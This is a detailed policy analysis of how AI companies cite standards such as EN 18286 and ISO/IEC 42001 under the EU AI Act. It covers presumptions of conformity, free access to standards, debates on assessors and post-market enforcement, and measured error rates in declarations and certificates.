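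The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request did not resolve this. The request includes a standard on quality management, but recital 4 of the same decision describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15. The Commission's review checklist also suits a quality management standard badly, because it calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 had a clause on competence and another on resources, as a quality management standard more or less must.

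The objection does not apply to the row for Article 11(1), because Article 11 is in Section 2. On the strictest reading, then, the only legal benefit of a long quality management standard would be a presumption that the provider wrote its documentation on time, which is very unlikely to be what anyone intended.

The evidence for the generous reading is stronger. The Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17 and rejected it because of its content, which would have made little sense if no standard could give one. It then published the reference to EN 18286, whose table is almost entirely about Article 17. The strongest evidence is probably the legislators' addition to Article 40(2) about both sections, since the Commission can't extend the presumption by its own practice. The Official Journal of the European Union published that addition on 24 July 2026.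 Smith, commenting on the draft before this was settled, wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17.

The wording of Article 40(1) still stands, and only a court can settle the matter. The stakes for a provider are modest, though. If it lost the argument, its procedures and records under EN 18286 would still be good evidence that it meets Article 17, but it would have to prove compliance itself rather than leave an authority to disprove it.

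### Clauses applied and versions sold

A company that applies only some clauses of a standard can still benefit from the presumption for the provisions linked to those clauses. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool follows all of EN 18286 except the requirements on reporting serious incidents. It keeps the presumption for most of Article 17(1) but loses it for the incident procedure. It can no longer say that it "conforms to EN 18286" without mentioning the exception, which a brochure will probably omit.

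The list of standards in the technical documentation should reveal the gap, and authorities can demand that documentation. A customer generally can't, but it can ask the supplier for a list of the clauses applied. A supplier that did the work should already have one. For EN 18286, the list need only cover the "shall" sentences, not the guidance.

Deciding whether a company has met a given requirement is often the hardest part, because assessors can interpret the same wording differently. If a standard requires staff to be competent for their tasks, one assessor might accept a certificate from a two-day course on machine learning, while another might ask the employee to explain why the team chose its test data.

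AI systems change more often than most products, so evidence goes out of date quickly. Test results are tied fairly closely to the version tested. A spoofing test on version 4 of a face scanner is weak evidence about version 5 if the developer has replaced the software that detects fakes. Evidence of quality management lasts longer because it concerns procedures, but they must be the procedures that produced the version on sale. If an outside auditor examines the recruitment firm in March 2027, and in September the firm buys a new ranking model from a contractor and installs it without the usual reviews, the audit report is still accurate about March. But customers now use a tool that never went through the process the report describes.

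### Three claims about EN 18286

"We conform to EN 18286:2026 and are therefore presumed to meet Article 17(1)" is a sound claim if the company is a provider of high-risk systems, applied all the linked clauses and met the conditions in the table. The claim depends on the generous reading of Article 40(1), which is probably right. The word "presumed" should stay, because an authority may still show that the company does not meet the requirement.

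The claim "We conform to EN 18286:2026 and therefore meet Article 9" is wrong however well the company applied the standard or manages risk, because Table ZA.1 has no row for Article 9. The company could fairly say that its quality system includes a risk management process and that it demonstrates compliance with Article 9 separately, in the technical documentation.

The broadest claim, "We conform to EN 18286:2026 and are therefore AI Act compliant", repeats the same error many times. Nothing in the table covers the requirements on training data, logging, human oversight or accuracy. The standard also does not replace the conformity assessment, the declaration or the registration.

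Organisations that know the subject well come close to making this claim. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, describes the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard provided no such presumption on that date, and has never provided one for the Act as a whole. According to the same release, BSI's experts helped to lead the drafting. A day later, BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) tied the standard to Article 17 and explained that it complements other standards on subjects such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. The contrast suggests loose wording by the press office more than a misunderstanding of the standard, but a supplier who copied the 23 July wording into a tender would be making a false statement.

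### What software can check

Software works well for looking up editions and Official Journal references if someone keeps the data clean. A program needs the full prefix to tell EN 18286:2026 from oSIST prEN 18286:2026, and it should take legal status from the Official Journal, not a shop's catalogue. It can also compare the version number in a test report with the one in the declaration of conformity, and search Table ZA.1 for a row on Article 9.

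Other parts of the check depend on facts about the company that no database holds. A contract may determine whether a firm is a provider or a deployer, and an engineer has to judge whether a model update was large enough to make an old test worthless. Software can collect the relevant documents, but a person has to make the decisions and take responsibility for them.

Language models can also invent references. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The same error is easy to make with standards, because their numbers follow a simple pattern and an invented one looks as plausible as a real one. It is also the easiest error to catch, since a catalogue search will show that the number does not exist.

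A wrong link between a real standard and a real legal duty is harder to spot. Press coverage of EN 18286 often uses the phrase "risk management", so a model that has read it could easily conclude that the standard covers Article 9. If the model has Table ZA.1, it only has to read the table. Documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 have no such table for the AI Act, so a model, like a human expert, has to compare the texts and judge.

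Published Annex ZA tables could serve as an answer key for testing how well language models make these comparisons. The test should include many provisions for which the correct answer is "no clause". Otherwise, a model that links every provision to every clause would get a misleadingly high score, even though it would miss misapplied citations.

Standards bodies are starting to offer their own tools. KAN's *The end of the "paywall" for standards?*, an article from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the German standards institute DIN plans an assistant based on Google's Gemini model. It is meant to guide users through a series of questions to an answer that cites the relevant clauses. Working from the text of the standards should reduce invented references, and users can check the cited clauses, but only if they have access to the standard. The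 article gives no figures on the assistant's accuracy.

### Access to the text

For a long time, people had to buy a standard to read it. The steps of the check that require reading clauses therefore cost money, which was hardest on people with no commercial reason to pay, such as journalists, patients and rejected job applicants.

The Court of Justice of the European Union changed the rules on access to harmonised standards on 5 March 2024. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, and the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, summarises the Court's reasoning that such standards become part of EU law once EU legislation incorporates them, and that people should be able to read the law free of charge.

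The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once their references appear in the Official Journal. Before then, in its view, a standard has no legal effects and the ruling does not apply. On this reading, the public had no right to read EN 18286 between July and October 2026, when standards bodies were already promoting it and companies were already deciding what to claim about it.

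National standards bodies have responded in different ways. Slovenia decided to pay for free access with public funds. DIN lets people read standards online for free but charges for downloads and printed copies. KAN reports that of 24,982 European standards in early 2026, CEN and CENELEC classed 3,614 as harmonised, and that DIN offered 446 of those, about one in eight, for free. The rest are not necessarily breaches of the ruling, because the 3,614 are standards written at the Commission's request, and some may not have been cited in the Official Journal. Still, a reader can't assume that a particular harmonised standard will be on DIN's free platform.

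Reading a standard on screen is enough to look at Table ZA.1, but it is of little use to someone who wants software to compare the whole standard with a company's documents. Companies need a licence to feed standards into their own AI systems, and DIN's licensing arm sees demand from companies that want to do this.

ILPLab (2025), an information law lab in Amsterdam, tried to exercise this right by using the ruling to obtain standards in the Netherlands. In part of its study, it criticises the arguments that Dutch government bodies made in response. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of the Commission's standards policy unit interpreted the case law broadly, to mean that standards should be public, free and accessible, according to a summary by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. He said that one aim of the reform the Commission proposed in October was to carry out the Court's rulings.

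A second judgment, on 21 April 2026, extended to international standards. IBF Solutions, which sells CE marking software, explains the case in *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to enforce limits on cigarette emissions under an EU directive that relied on ISO measurement methods. The Court held that people must have free and effective access to international standards that such a directive refers to, so that they can check whether companies comply with the law, and that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment because they read it as leaving copyright intact and confirming that their current access arrangements are lawful.

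Neither judgment gives the public a right to read ISO/IEC 42001, which the AI Act does not mention and which has no Official Journal reference under the Act. To check a claim against more than the standard's scope clause, a reader has to buy the standard or ask the company to quote the clause it relies on.

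## Three views on who can catch a misapplied citation

Few buyers will pay for a standard and read it clause by clause, so most misapplied citations will go unnoticed unless somebody else looks for them. Testing and certification companies say they can do this checking, as they already do for other products. Many academics and consumer groups reply that under the AI Act hardly any outsider will check before a system goes on sale. Others would rather rely on authorities, courts and competitors to catch misapplied citations after that.

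Almost everyone in this debate writes about conformity assessment in general rather than misapplied citations, so applying their arguments to a citation in a brochure takes some care.

### The case for accredited assessors

*Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026) is a position paper from TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies. It traces the companies' work back more than 200 years to the Industrial Revolution, when they helped manufacturers show the public that new machines were safe. The association sees AI as the next technology in this history.

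Most of the paper concerns how assessors may use AI, but its argument about accountability applies more widely. TIC Council wants an identified person or organisation to answer for each decision, however much of the checking is done by software. A claim on a company's website often isn't vouched for by anyone outside the company, whereas a certificate is issued by a named body that can lose its accreditation if it certifies carelessly.

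Assessors can also act directly against misapplied citations. EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires these bodies to forbid clients from suggesting that their certificate covers a product or anything else outside its scope, and to act when a client does so. A start-up that calls its chatbot "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is therefore probably breaking its contract with the certification body, which could suspend the certificate.

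*European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, makes the case for AI in particular. Notified bodies have assessed AI in medical devices for years, as a kind of medical software, and Team-NB expected the AI Act's difficulties to be mainly administrative and legal. The paper also notes that a notified body may examine the training and test data, and may run its own tests if the documentation does not clearly show compliance. No customer has these powers. The maker of a tumour detector would struggle to maintain a false claim about its training data once an assessor had examined the dataset.

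Although it represents professional assessors, Team-NB misapplies a citation when it adds that notified bodies may see the source code if tests and audits are not enough. It cites Article 74(13) of the Act, which gives that power to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on sale. Annex VII does give notified bodies access to the trained model and its parameters, but only as a last resort.

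The Commission proposed to remove the power to examine data for products such as medical devices and radio equipment. BSI (2026), whose Dutch subsidiary is a notified body, opposed this, warning that bias and gaps in the data might go undetected. BSI also conceded that approval for medical devices does not show that a notified body's staff can assess the risks specific to AI. It wanted authorities to check only that ability and to accept the rest of the earlier approval.

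There may also be too few assessors. In April 2025 Team-NB expected its members to build up capacity smoothly, but it was much more pessimistic after legislators agreed on the Digital Omnibus. It calculated that countries might not begin designating notified bodies under the AI Act until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate them and assess the affected medical devices before 2 August 2028. It blamed legislators for letting almost two years pass largely unused.

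All these organisations would earn money from more compulsory assessment, which is a reason to trust their confident claims a little less and to take their admissions seriously.

### The case that assessors mostly cannot

The simplest objection is that most high-risk systems have no outside assessor. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a Weizenbaum Institute policy paper, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) point out that providers check their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. In their view, this contradicts basic principles of independent oversight. The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung similarly argue in *The European Union's AI Act* (2024) that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress.

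A provider that misreads Annex ZA will probably misread it again when it checks its own paperwork. Berendt and colleagues give two examples of harm that, they say, internal checks failed to detect or disclose. One is Rotterdam's system for predicting welfare fraud, which journalists found disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. The other is Workday's software for screening job applicants. This second example is weaker than they suggest, because the US court only allowed an age discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action. It did not confirm that the software had a discriminatory effect, as they imply.

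A second objection is that a company chooses and pays its assessor, so a strict assessor risks losing clients to a lenient one. Critics often point to the French manufacturer that sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone while it held a notified body's certificate. Assessors reply that accreditation and supervision by the authorities keep them honest, a view shared by writers from the German accreditation body. Berendt and colleagues note that experts disagree about what independence requires. Some would rule out any financial relationship, while others accept a paid audit if the auditor manages the conflict of interest. Berendt and colleagues' own definition is closer to the second position, since it includes accredited assessors as long as no dependency compromises their impartiality.

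The third objection would hold even if every assessor were incorruptible. Some standards leave value judgements to the company, and an assessor can confirm only that the company has made them. For example, a standard might require the maker of a hiring tool to choose a measure of fairness, set a limit and test against it. One company might allow a gap of two percentage points between the rates at which its tool wrongly rejects men and women, while another allows ten, and both would conform. If both then advertised "fair hiring, assessed against the standard", the assessor could not cite a clause that contradicts the second company's claim.

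In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that "standardisation is arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur" (quoted in Berendt et al.). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues that the Act in effect delegates political decisions to standards bodies, although the EU's system assumes that these bodies decide only technical matters.

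*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), which the European consumer organisation BEUC wrote with ANEC, proposes that EU law name subjects on which standards may not underpin legislation, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. It also calls for legislation that does rely on standards to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. Both changes would help anyone checking a citation, because they could then tell from the claim alone that it was wrong to rely on a technical standard for fundamental rights.

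The European Commission (2025) accepted part of the criticism in a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, acknowledging that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". But it said that its request to the standards bodies calls for expertise in fundamental rights, and that groups such as Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, take part in the drafting. Their participation may well improve the standards, but it does not settle who should decide whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable.

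### The Ombudsman's request

The same campaign group took its concerns about openness to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted the committee's minutes and working documents made public.

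The European Commission replied that it held no documents showing who employs the experts and did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes directly. A few of its officials can open the committee's folders on an online platform, but the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a survey by a JTC 21 task group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint that large technology companies dominate the committee. But the "independents" may include consultants with undisclosed clients, and the campaigners wanted to know about such ties.

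In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies. In her November decision she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make these bodies' procedures more open. Two days later she publicised this request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

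The European Ombudsman's request mainly supports the critics. When she opened the inquiry, she had already observed that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, which is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument. If private committees make such choices, the public has a good reason to know who sits on them.

However, she found no maladministration, and her favourable view of the Commission's review counts against any suggestion that industry writes the rules unchecked. Her inquiry covered how the committee drafts standards, not how companies cite them afterwards. More openness would help with citations only indirectly, for example by letting an assessor see what the drafters meant by an ambiguous clause.

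### The case for checks after sale

For most high-risk uses, EU legislators already rely heavily on enforcement after sale. The Commission defended this choice in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, arguing that internal checks were reasonable if authorities enforced the law strongly afterwards, because AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop.

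Industry associations make the argument about cost. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology trade association, called for a delay to the high-risk rules and for real simplification. BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the main German industry federation, asked for proportionate and "workable" obligations. Both papers mainly criticize the duties companies face before sale, which is only half of this view, because lighter checks before sale benefit the public only if false claims have consequences later.

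The other half comes from economics. In his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that it costs less to administer because courts deal only with cases in which something has gone wrong. Regulation, he argued, works better when a company could not pay for the harm it causes or would probably escape a lawsuit. He concluded that a sensible system often needs both.

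Misapplied citations fit the first half of his argument quite well. The company knows which clauses it applied, while an authority would have to find out. An assessor cannot correct a brochure that the marketing department writes months after the visit, but anyone can read the brochure once it is published. A competitor that has lost a tender has the expertise to spot a false claim and a motive to report it. The US Federal Trade Commission did not need a prior approval scheme to challenge IntelliVision's accuracy claims.

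A company that cares only about money will refrain from making a false claim when the penalty, multiplied by the probability of receiving it, is greater than the gain from the claim. Suppose a false claim about a standard wins a supplier a contract with a profit of €300,000. If authorities catch one such claim in five, a fine of just over €1.5 million is enough to deter the supplier. If they catch one in fifty, the fine has to exceed €15 million, which would bankrupt many suppliers and which a court might well consider disproportionate for one false sentence.

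Supporters of this view therefore have good reason to want more disclosure, which raises *p* without raising the fine. Berendt and colleagues, who otherwise belong with the critics, propose a central register of audit results that authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public could consult. They also want public funding for organisations that help people bring complaints. They expect collective lawsuits to help too, although they attribute these to Article 77 of the Act, which actually deals with the powers of authorities that protect fundamental rights. (The Act opens the way to collective lawsuits in Article 110.)

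The approach is weak because it usually works only after somebody has been harmed, or at least misled. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, let alone that its maker had cited the wrong standard. Penalties also have less effect on honest mistakes. A company that believes EN 18286 covers Article 9 does not think it is taking a risk, though the prospect of a large fine might persuade it to ask a lawyer first.

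### Where the views agree

The views overlap more than their disagreements suggest. Two of the nine people who wrote the Weizenbaum paper, Vasilios Danos and Fabian Langer, work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company. The paper's first recommendation is compulsory outside audits for all high-risk systems. The Commission could require these in the remaining Annex III areas through a delegated act (a legal measure that amends details of a law). Much of the second view is therefore a complaint that the Act makes too little use of assessors. Only the objections about payment and value judgements are criticisms of assessors themselves.

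The assessors don't claim that certificates make market surveillance unnecessary. TIC Council lists market surveillance as one of five parts of a working system, together with accreditation, conformity assessment, standards and the science of measurement. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, calls for countries to build up testing and market surveillance quickly.

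Assessors and critics both doubt that a single check at launch is enough. Berendt and colleagues compare AI systems to cars, which need regular inspections, and TIC Council promotes continuous monitoring and remote audits. Neither side treats an audit as proof of safety, and Berendt and colleagues say that outside audits reduce risks but don't guarantee that a system is free of defects.

Some assessors share the critics' dissatisfaction with the standards. TÜV AUSTRIA (2023) found it alarming that the draft Act and the European standards work had both dropped real guarantees of how an AI system functions, supposedly because these were unrealistic and too complex. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly describes JTC 21's standards as oriented towards procedure and documentation, and suggests that a benchmarking institute could add more substantive ones. If both are right, a company could cite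 such a standard correctly and a buyer would still learn little about whether the product works.

Consumer groups also accept some standards. In a notice that CEN-CENELEC published, ANEC welcomed EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified". This is consistent with the paper ANEC wrote with BEUC, since an assessor can verify whether a company has an incident-reporting procedure without deciding any ethical question.

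### Five questions that divide them

What remains in dispute is largely a matter of fact, and five questions cover most of it.

1. **How common are misapplied citations?** If they are rare, it is hard to justify paying an assessor to examine every system. If they are very common, authorities that can investigate only a few dozen cases a year will barely affect them.
2. **Does an assessor see the claim?** The best assessor in Europe cannot correct a sentence that nobody shows to an assessor. This depends on which systems the law sends to a notified body, and on whether the assessment extends to advertising as well as technical documentation.
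3. **Do assessors find faults when they look?** The first view needs the answer to be yes, at least usually, even though the company under assessment pays the bill.
4. **Can an outsider authenticate a certificate?** A careful audit is of little use to a buyer who cannot distinguish its certificate from a forged one, or see which products and departments it covers. Authorities and competitors face the same problem when they check a claim after sale.
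5. **Do penalties reach the claim?** A law may punish an unsafe product or a false declaration of conformity and still leave "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" untouched. Where a law does cover such wording, deterrence still depends on how often anyone enforces it and on whether the fine exceeds what the company gained.

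## How often standards are misapplied: what has been measured

Nobody appears to have published a count of misapplied ISO, IEEE or NIST citations in claims about AI, so any percentage quoted would come from a measurement of something else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, calls for independent watchdogs to grade companies' public claims against written criteria. One criterion is whether a claim gives enough detail about methods for someone with similar access to reproduce it. Such grading would produce something close to the missing count.

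The nearest measurements cover medical software, the paperwork for electrical goods, and ISO certificates in general. They often combine faults that should be counted separately. A forged claim rests on a fabricated document, such as a certificate that no certification body issued. A false claim is untrue but involves no fabrication, as when a company says it is certified but its certificate has expired. A loose claim is partly true but leads readers to believe more than the evidence supports. "Certified by ISO" is often a loose claim, because ISO does not certify anyone, but a company that uses the phrase may well hold a genuine certificate from a certification body.

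### What companies say about medical AI

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) is the best comparison of AI marketing with an official record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most of the medical devices it clears for sale. Clark and colleagues went through the clearances from November 2021 to March 2022 by hand, picked out 119 devices with substantial software, and compared each summary with the company's marketing.

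A device counted as "discrepant" if its marketing advertised AI but its summary didn't mention AI and the FDA's list of AI devices didn't include it. Fifteen devices, or 12.6 percent, were discrepant. One was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its marketing advertised "cutting-edge AI", but its summary mentioned an algorithm and not AI. Eight others were "contentious" because their marketing only hinted at AI with words such as "smart". The other 96 were consistent.

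The 12.6 percent figure probably understates how often a claim about AI went beyond the record, because companies made no such claim for 52 of the 119 devices. Excluding those and the contentious ones leaves 59 devices that companies openly marketed as using AI. The 15 devices whose claims went beyond the record are about 25 percent of those 59.

Some of the 15 may not be real discrepancies, though. A summary that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that the FDA never considered the AI, since applicants follow no uniform format. The categories also overlap, because the phrase "predictive analytics" appears in the definitions of both "discrepant" and "contentious". Two readers could easily have sorted the same device differently, and Clark and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders. Their study also doesn't cover technical standards, so we can only guess whether a company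 that exaggerates its FDA clearance would exaggerate its ISO certificate too.

In January 2023, Fehr, Citro and colleagues searched for public documentation on 14 CE-marked AI products for radiology, all in a medium-to-high risk class, and scored it on 55 questions (*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, 2024). The median product got 29.1 percent of the possible points, and scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent. Five of the 13 vendors named ISO or IEEE standards on their websites.

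That figure counts citations, and Fehr and colleagues point out that their scores do not reflect whether the information is correct. One researcher did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, so the number of vendors citing standards may be higher. They came across one conflict over legal status. The product directory they used listed Transpara, an aid for detecting breast cancer, in class IIb under the current EU regulation, while the EU's own database listed it in class IIa under the older directive.

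Later studies suggest that outsiders would often struggle to check a claim. For AI devices that analyse images of the eye, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found details of the trials behind an approval only on the FDA's website, and none for devices approved in Europe or Australia. FDA records are also incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices and found that the summaries described any part of a study for only 53.3 percent of them, gave a sample size for 46.7 percent, and gave the participants' demographic characteristics for 4.5 percent. Any count of misapplied citations will therefore need a category for claims that outsiders cannot check.

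Outside medicine, there are lists of vendors that cite a given document. TrustAtlas' *AI vendors aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* names 47, from Anthropic to HiddenLayer, and notes that they declare this alignment themselves. The number of independent companies is smaller, because Microsoft appears alongside its subsidiary Nuance and its product GitHub Copilot, and Salesforce alongside Slack. A rate can't be calculated without knowing how many vendors TrustAtlas examined, and the list does not show which parts of the framework each company applied. The page's advice to buyers is also a small example of loose wording, because it calls "holding NIST AI RMF" a meaningful baseline although NIST issues no credential for the framework.

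A count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be more reliable, since each has an issuer and a date. But it would not show how holders describe their certificates to customers.

### Declarations of conformity for electrical goods

Market surveillance authorities in Europe have come closest to measuring wrong citations. In joint campaigns, authorities from several countries obtain samples of one kind of product, ask for the declarations of conformity, and check their contents. Many of these campaigns concern electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), which mainly means that a device must not disturb other equipment. The national EMC authorities cooperate in a group called EMC ADCO.

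| Campaign | Declarations seen | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, 2015 | 62 | 28 | 45% |
| EMC campaign, 2016–17 | 47 | 5 | 11% |
| LED lighting, 2019–20 | 75 | 13 | 17% |
| USB hubs, 2021–22 | 64 | 20 | 31% |
| Solar inverters, after 2014 | 11 | 6 | 55% |

EMC ADCO's *8th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2016-2017* (2018) reports the lowest share. The highest comes from an EMC ADCO campaign on solar inverters, but it is based on only 11 declarations and deserves little weight.

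The table leaves out declarations that the authorities never received. For USB hubs, EMC ADCO's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022) records 13 of 77 as missing. Of all 77 hubs, only 57 percent had a correct declaration. For lighting, 22 of 97 declarations were missing.

"Faulty" covers any defect, including a missing signature, so most of these declarations may not have misapplied a standard. Among USB hubs, the most common fault listed was in the manufacturer's name or address. The authorities found a proper dated reference to the standards in 96 percent of the declarations, all but two or three. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020) gives 97 percent for lighting, based on 66 declarations.

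Those percentages may understate the manufacturers' errors. The faults listed for USB hubs account for at most about 12 of the 20 faulty declarations, and the other eight or so have no stated cause. The criterion is also narrow, so a declaration that gave the full number and date of an unsuitable standard might have passed.

The closest thing to a direct measurement is an older report by ADCO R&TTE, the equivalent group for radio equipment. Its *Report on the 7th Joint Cross-Border R&TTE Market Surveillance Campaign* (2015) covers 79 drones. Manufacturers could then use either a full declaration or a short one, which did not need to list standards. Of the 37 full declarations, 7 (19 percent) failed the requirement on "applied standards (including date/version)", but this category doesn't separate a wrong standard from a missing version number. Even if the 37 had been a random sample, the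 true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 and 34 percent.

The EU has since replaced the directive behind that campaign. Drones were a new and fast-growing market in 2015, and some authorities noticed that manufacturers struggled to build a compliant product from different subcontractors' radio parts. One manufacturer admitted that its CE-marked drones were the American version, whose remote control had a declared power ten times the European limit. AI companies that build on other firms' models are arguably in a similar position to these drone makers, more so than the makers of lamps or USB hubs.

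Correct declarations were an unreliable guide to whether products complied. Among USB hubs, 37 of the 44 with a correct declaration stayed within the limits for electrical disturbance, compared with 6 of the 20 with a faulty one. Lighting products did not show this pattern, since 48 of the 62 with a correct declaration passed, as did 11 of the 13 with a faulty one. Across both groups, about one in five products with a correct declaration was non-compliant.

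Declarations for LED lighting show some signs of improvement. They were correct for 40 percent of products in the authorities' first campaign in 2011 and for 64 percent in 2019–20. Eighteen countries took part in 2011 and eleven in the later campaign, so part of the difference may come from who took the samples and where.

How far these shares apply to the whole market depends on how the authorities chose products to check. EMC ADCO describes its sampling as "quasi-random" across prices and countries of origin. In other campaigns, authorities usually choose products they expect to have problems. Partly for this reason, CASP (2022), an EU programme for joint product testing, warns that its results "do not provide a statistically solid picture" of the single market. The same caution applies to a more recent campaign on radio-controlled toys, which the European Commission (2026) announced in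 June. According to Spielwarenmesse's *EU testing finds majority of radio controlled toys fail interference standards*, 71 of 88 toys were non-compliant, and 61 fell short on warnings, markings or instructions, a much broader category than citing the wrong standards.

Marketing copy usually gets less scrutiny than a signed declaration, so the error rate on AI companies' websites could well be higher than in these campaigns.

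### Certificate claims and the register

The figures claimed for ISO certificates are much higher. Ivan Savov (2022), chair of a European federation of certification body associations, wrote of eliminating "the 25 percent accredited counterfeit certificates" from circulation, and another 20 to 25 percent that are fake and unaccredited. Taken literally, this would mean nearly half of all certificates are fake. Savov gives no sample or method and was arguing for a new validation tool, so his figures are best read as an insider's impression.

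Quality Digest (2023) reported that the team behind IAF CertSearch, a global register of accredited certificates, had identified 20,000 fake certificates. Replying to a reader who asked how, the magazine relayed that users write to the team about certificates they cannot find, and the team investigates. The 20,000 are therefore only cases that someone noticed, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate. They include both forged certificates and claims by companies whose genuine certificates had lapsed.

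*Study: Doubts about ISO 9001 quality certificates of Chinese companies* (2019) describes qualitative research by a group under Iñaki Heras-Saizarbitoria, who concluded that fake certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, were widespread among Chinese companies. The study gave no rate, but a reader's comment at Quality Digest credits it with the estimate that over a third of the world's roughly 800,000 certificates may be fraudulent. The comment puts the Chinese total at nearly 300,000, so about nine in ten Chinese certificates would have to be fake for China alone to account for a third of the world total.

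A better method would be to take a random sample of companies that claim a certificate and look each one up in the register. This is harder than it sounds because the register includes only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*, so it can't confirm a genuine certificate from an unaccredited body. Use of the register is also voluntary, according to *Warning*, a notice from the German accreditation body DAkkS about fraudsters who had put a fake copy of the register online.

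The gaps in the register may be large. The same Quality Digest reader searched it for a set of companies and found fewer than a quarter of them, then found the companies on the certification body's website. This is one person's experience, but a researcher who treated absence from the register as proof of a false claim would have wrongly accused more than three quarters of the companies.

Official bodies do not seem to have better data. The Philippine trade department (DTI) said in *Ending fake management systems certifications* that it knew of no comprehensive study of certificates there and had received no formal complaints. Savov's percentages and the 20,000 fakes predate ISO/IEC 42001, so neither measures AI certificates.

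### How to measure it properly

About 3 percent of the lighting declarations and 19 percent of the full declarations for drones contained faulty references to standards. Any estimate for AI claims needs a range at least that wide, though a study designed to measure the error rate in AI claims could narrow it considerably.

The study first needs a sampling frame, meaning a list from which to draw at random. The certificate register is unsuitable because, according to Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that examined it, users may not view or download a list of the certificates a body has issued. A list of certificate holders would also leave out every company that claims a certificate it never had. A better frame would list companies that sell AI systems, whether or not they cite a standard. For now, it could be built from suppliers in public tenders and product directories such as the one for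 radiology. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the EU's database of registered systems would be a more complete source for high-risk systems.

From each sampled company, the researchers would collect every public passage that cites an ISO, IEEE or NIST document to support a claim, and save a dated copy, since a standard's legal status can change. They would then pick one passage per company at random. If 5 in 13 companies cite such documents, as in the radiology study, the researchers would need to search about 1,040 companies to find 400 claims. At ten minutes per website, the search alone would take more than 170 hours. Medical companies are used to standards, so a smaller share of companies in other sectors may cite them, which would make the search longer.

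Taking several claims from each company would take less work but be less informative, because a company that misreads one standard will probably misread others. If the researchers took four claims from each of 100 companies, and claims from the same company had a correlation of 0.3, the 400 claims would carry only as much information as about 210 independent ones.

Two coders would independently read each claim and record which of the six kinds of error it contains, if any: wrong object, wrong legal benefit, partial coverage, misstated status, wrong certificate scope, or a superseded or non-existent document. One claim can contain several errors. The coders would also mark each misapplied claim as forged, false or loose, so that nobody could later count vague slogans as forgeries.

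Some claims will remain undecided, especially those about certificate scope, because a company may refuse to show its certificate. The researchers should report these claims openly. If 80 of 400 claims are misapplied and another 60 are undecided, the true share of misapplied claims in the sample is between 20 and 35 percent.

Raw agreement between coders can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Suppose two coders give the same verdict on 88 percent of claims, and each judges that 20 percent of the claims misapply a standard. If they had coded at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 68 percent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. Many researchers would accept that figure,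 but it is low enough to justify rewriting the coding rules after a pilot. A third person would settle the remaining disagreements.

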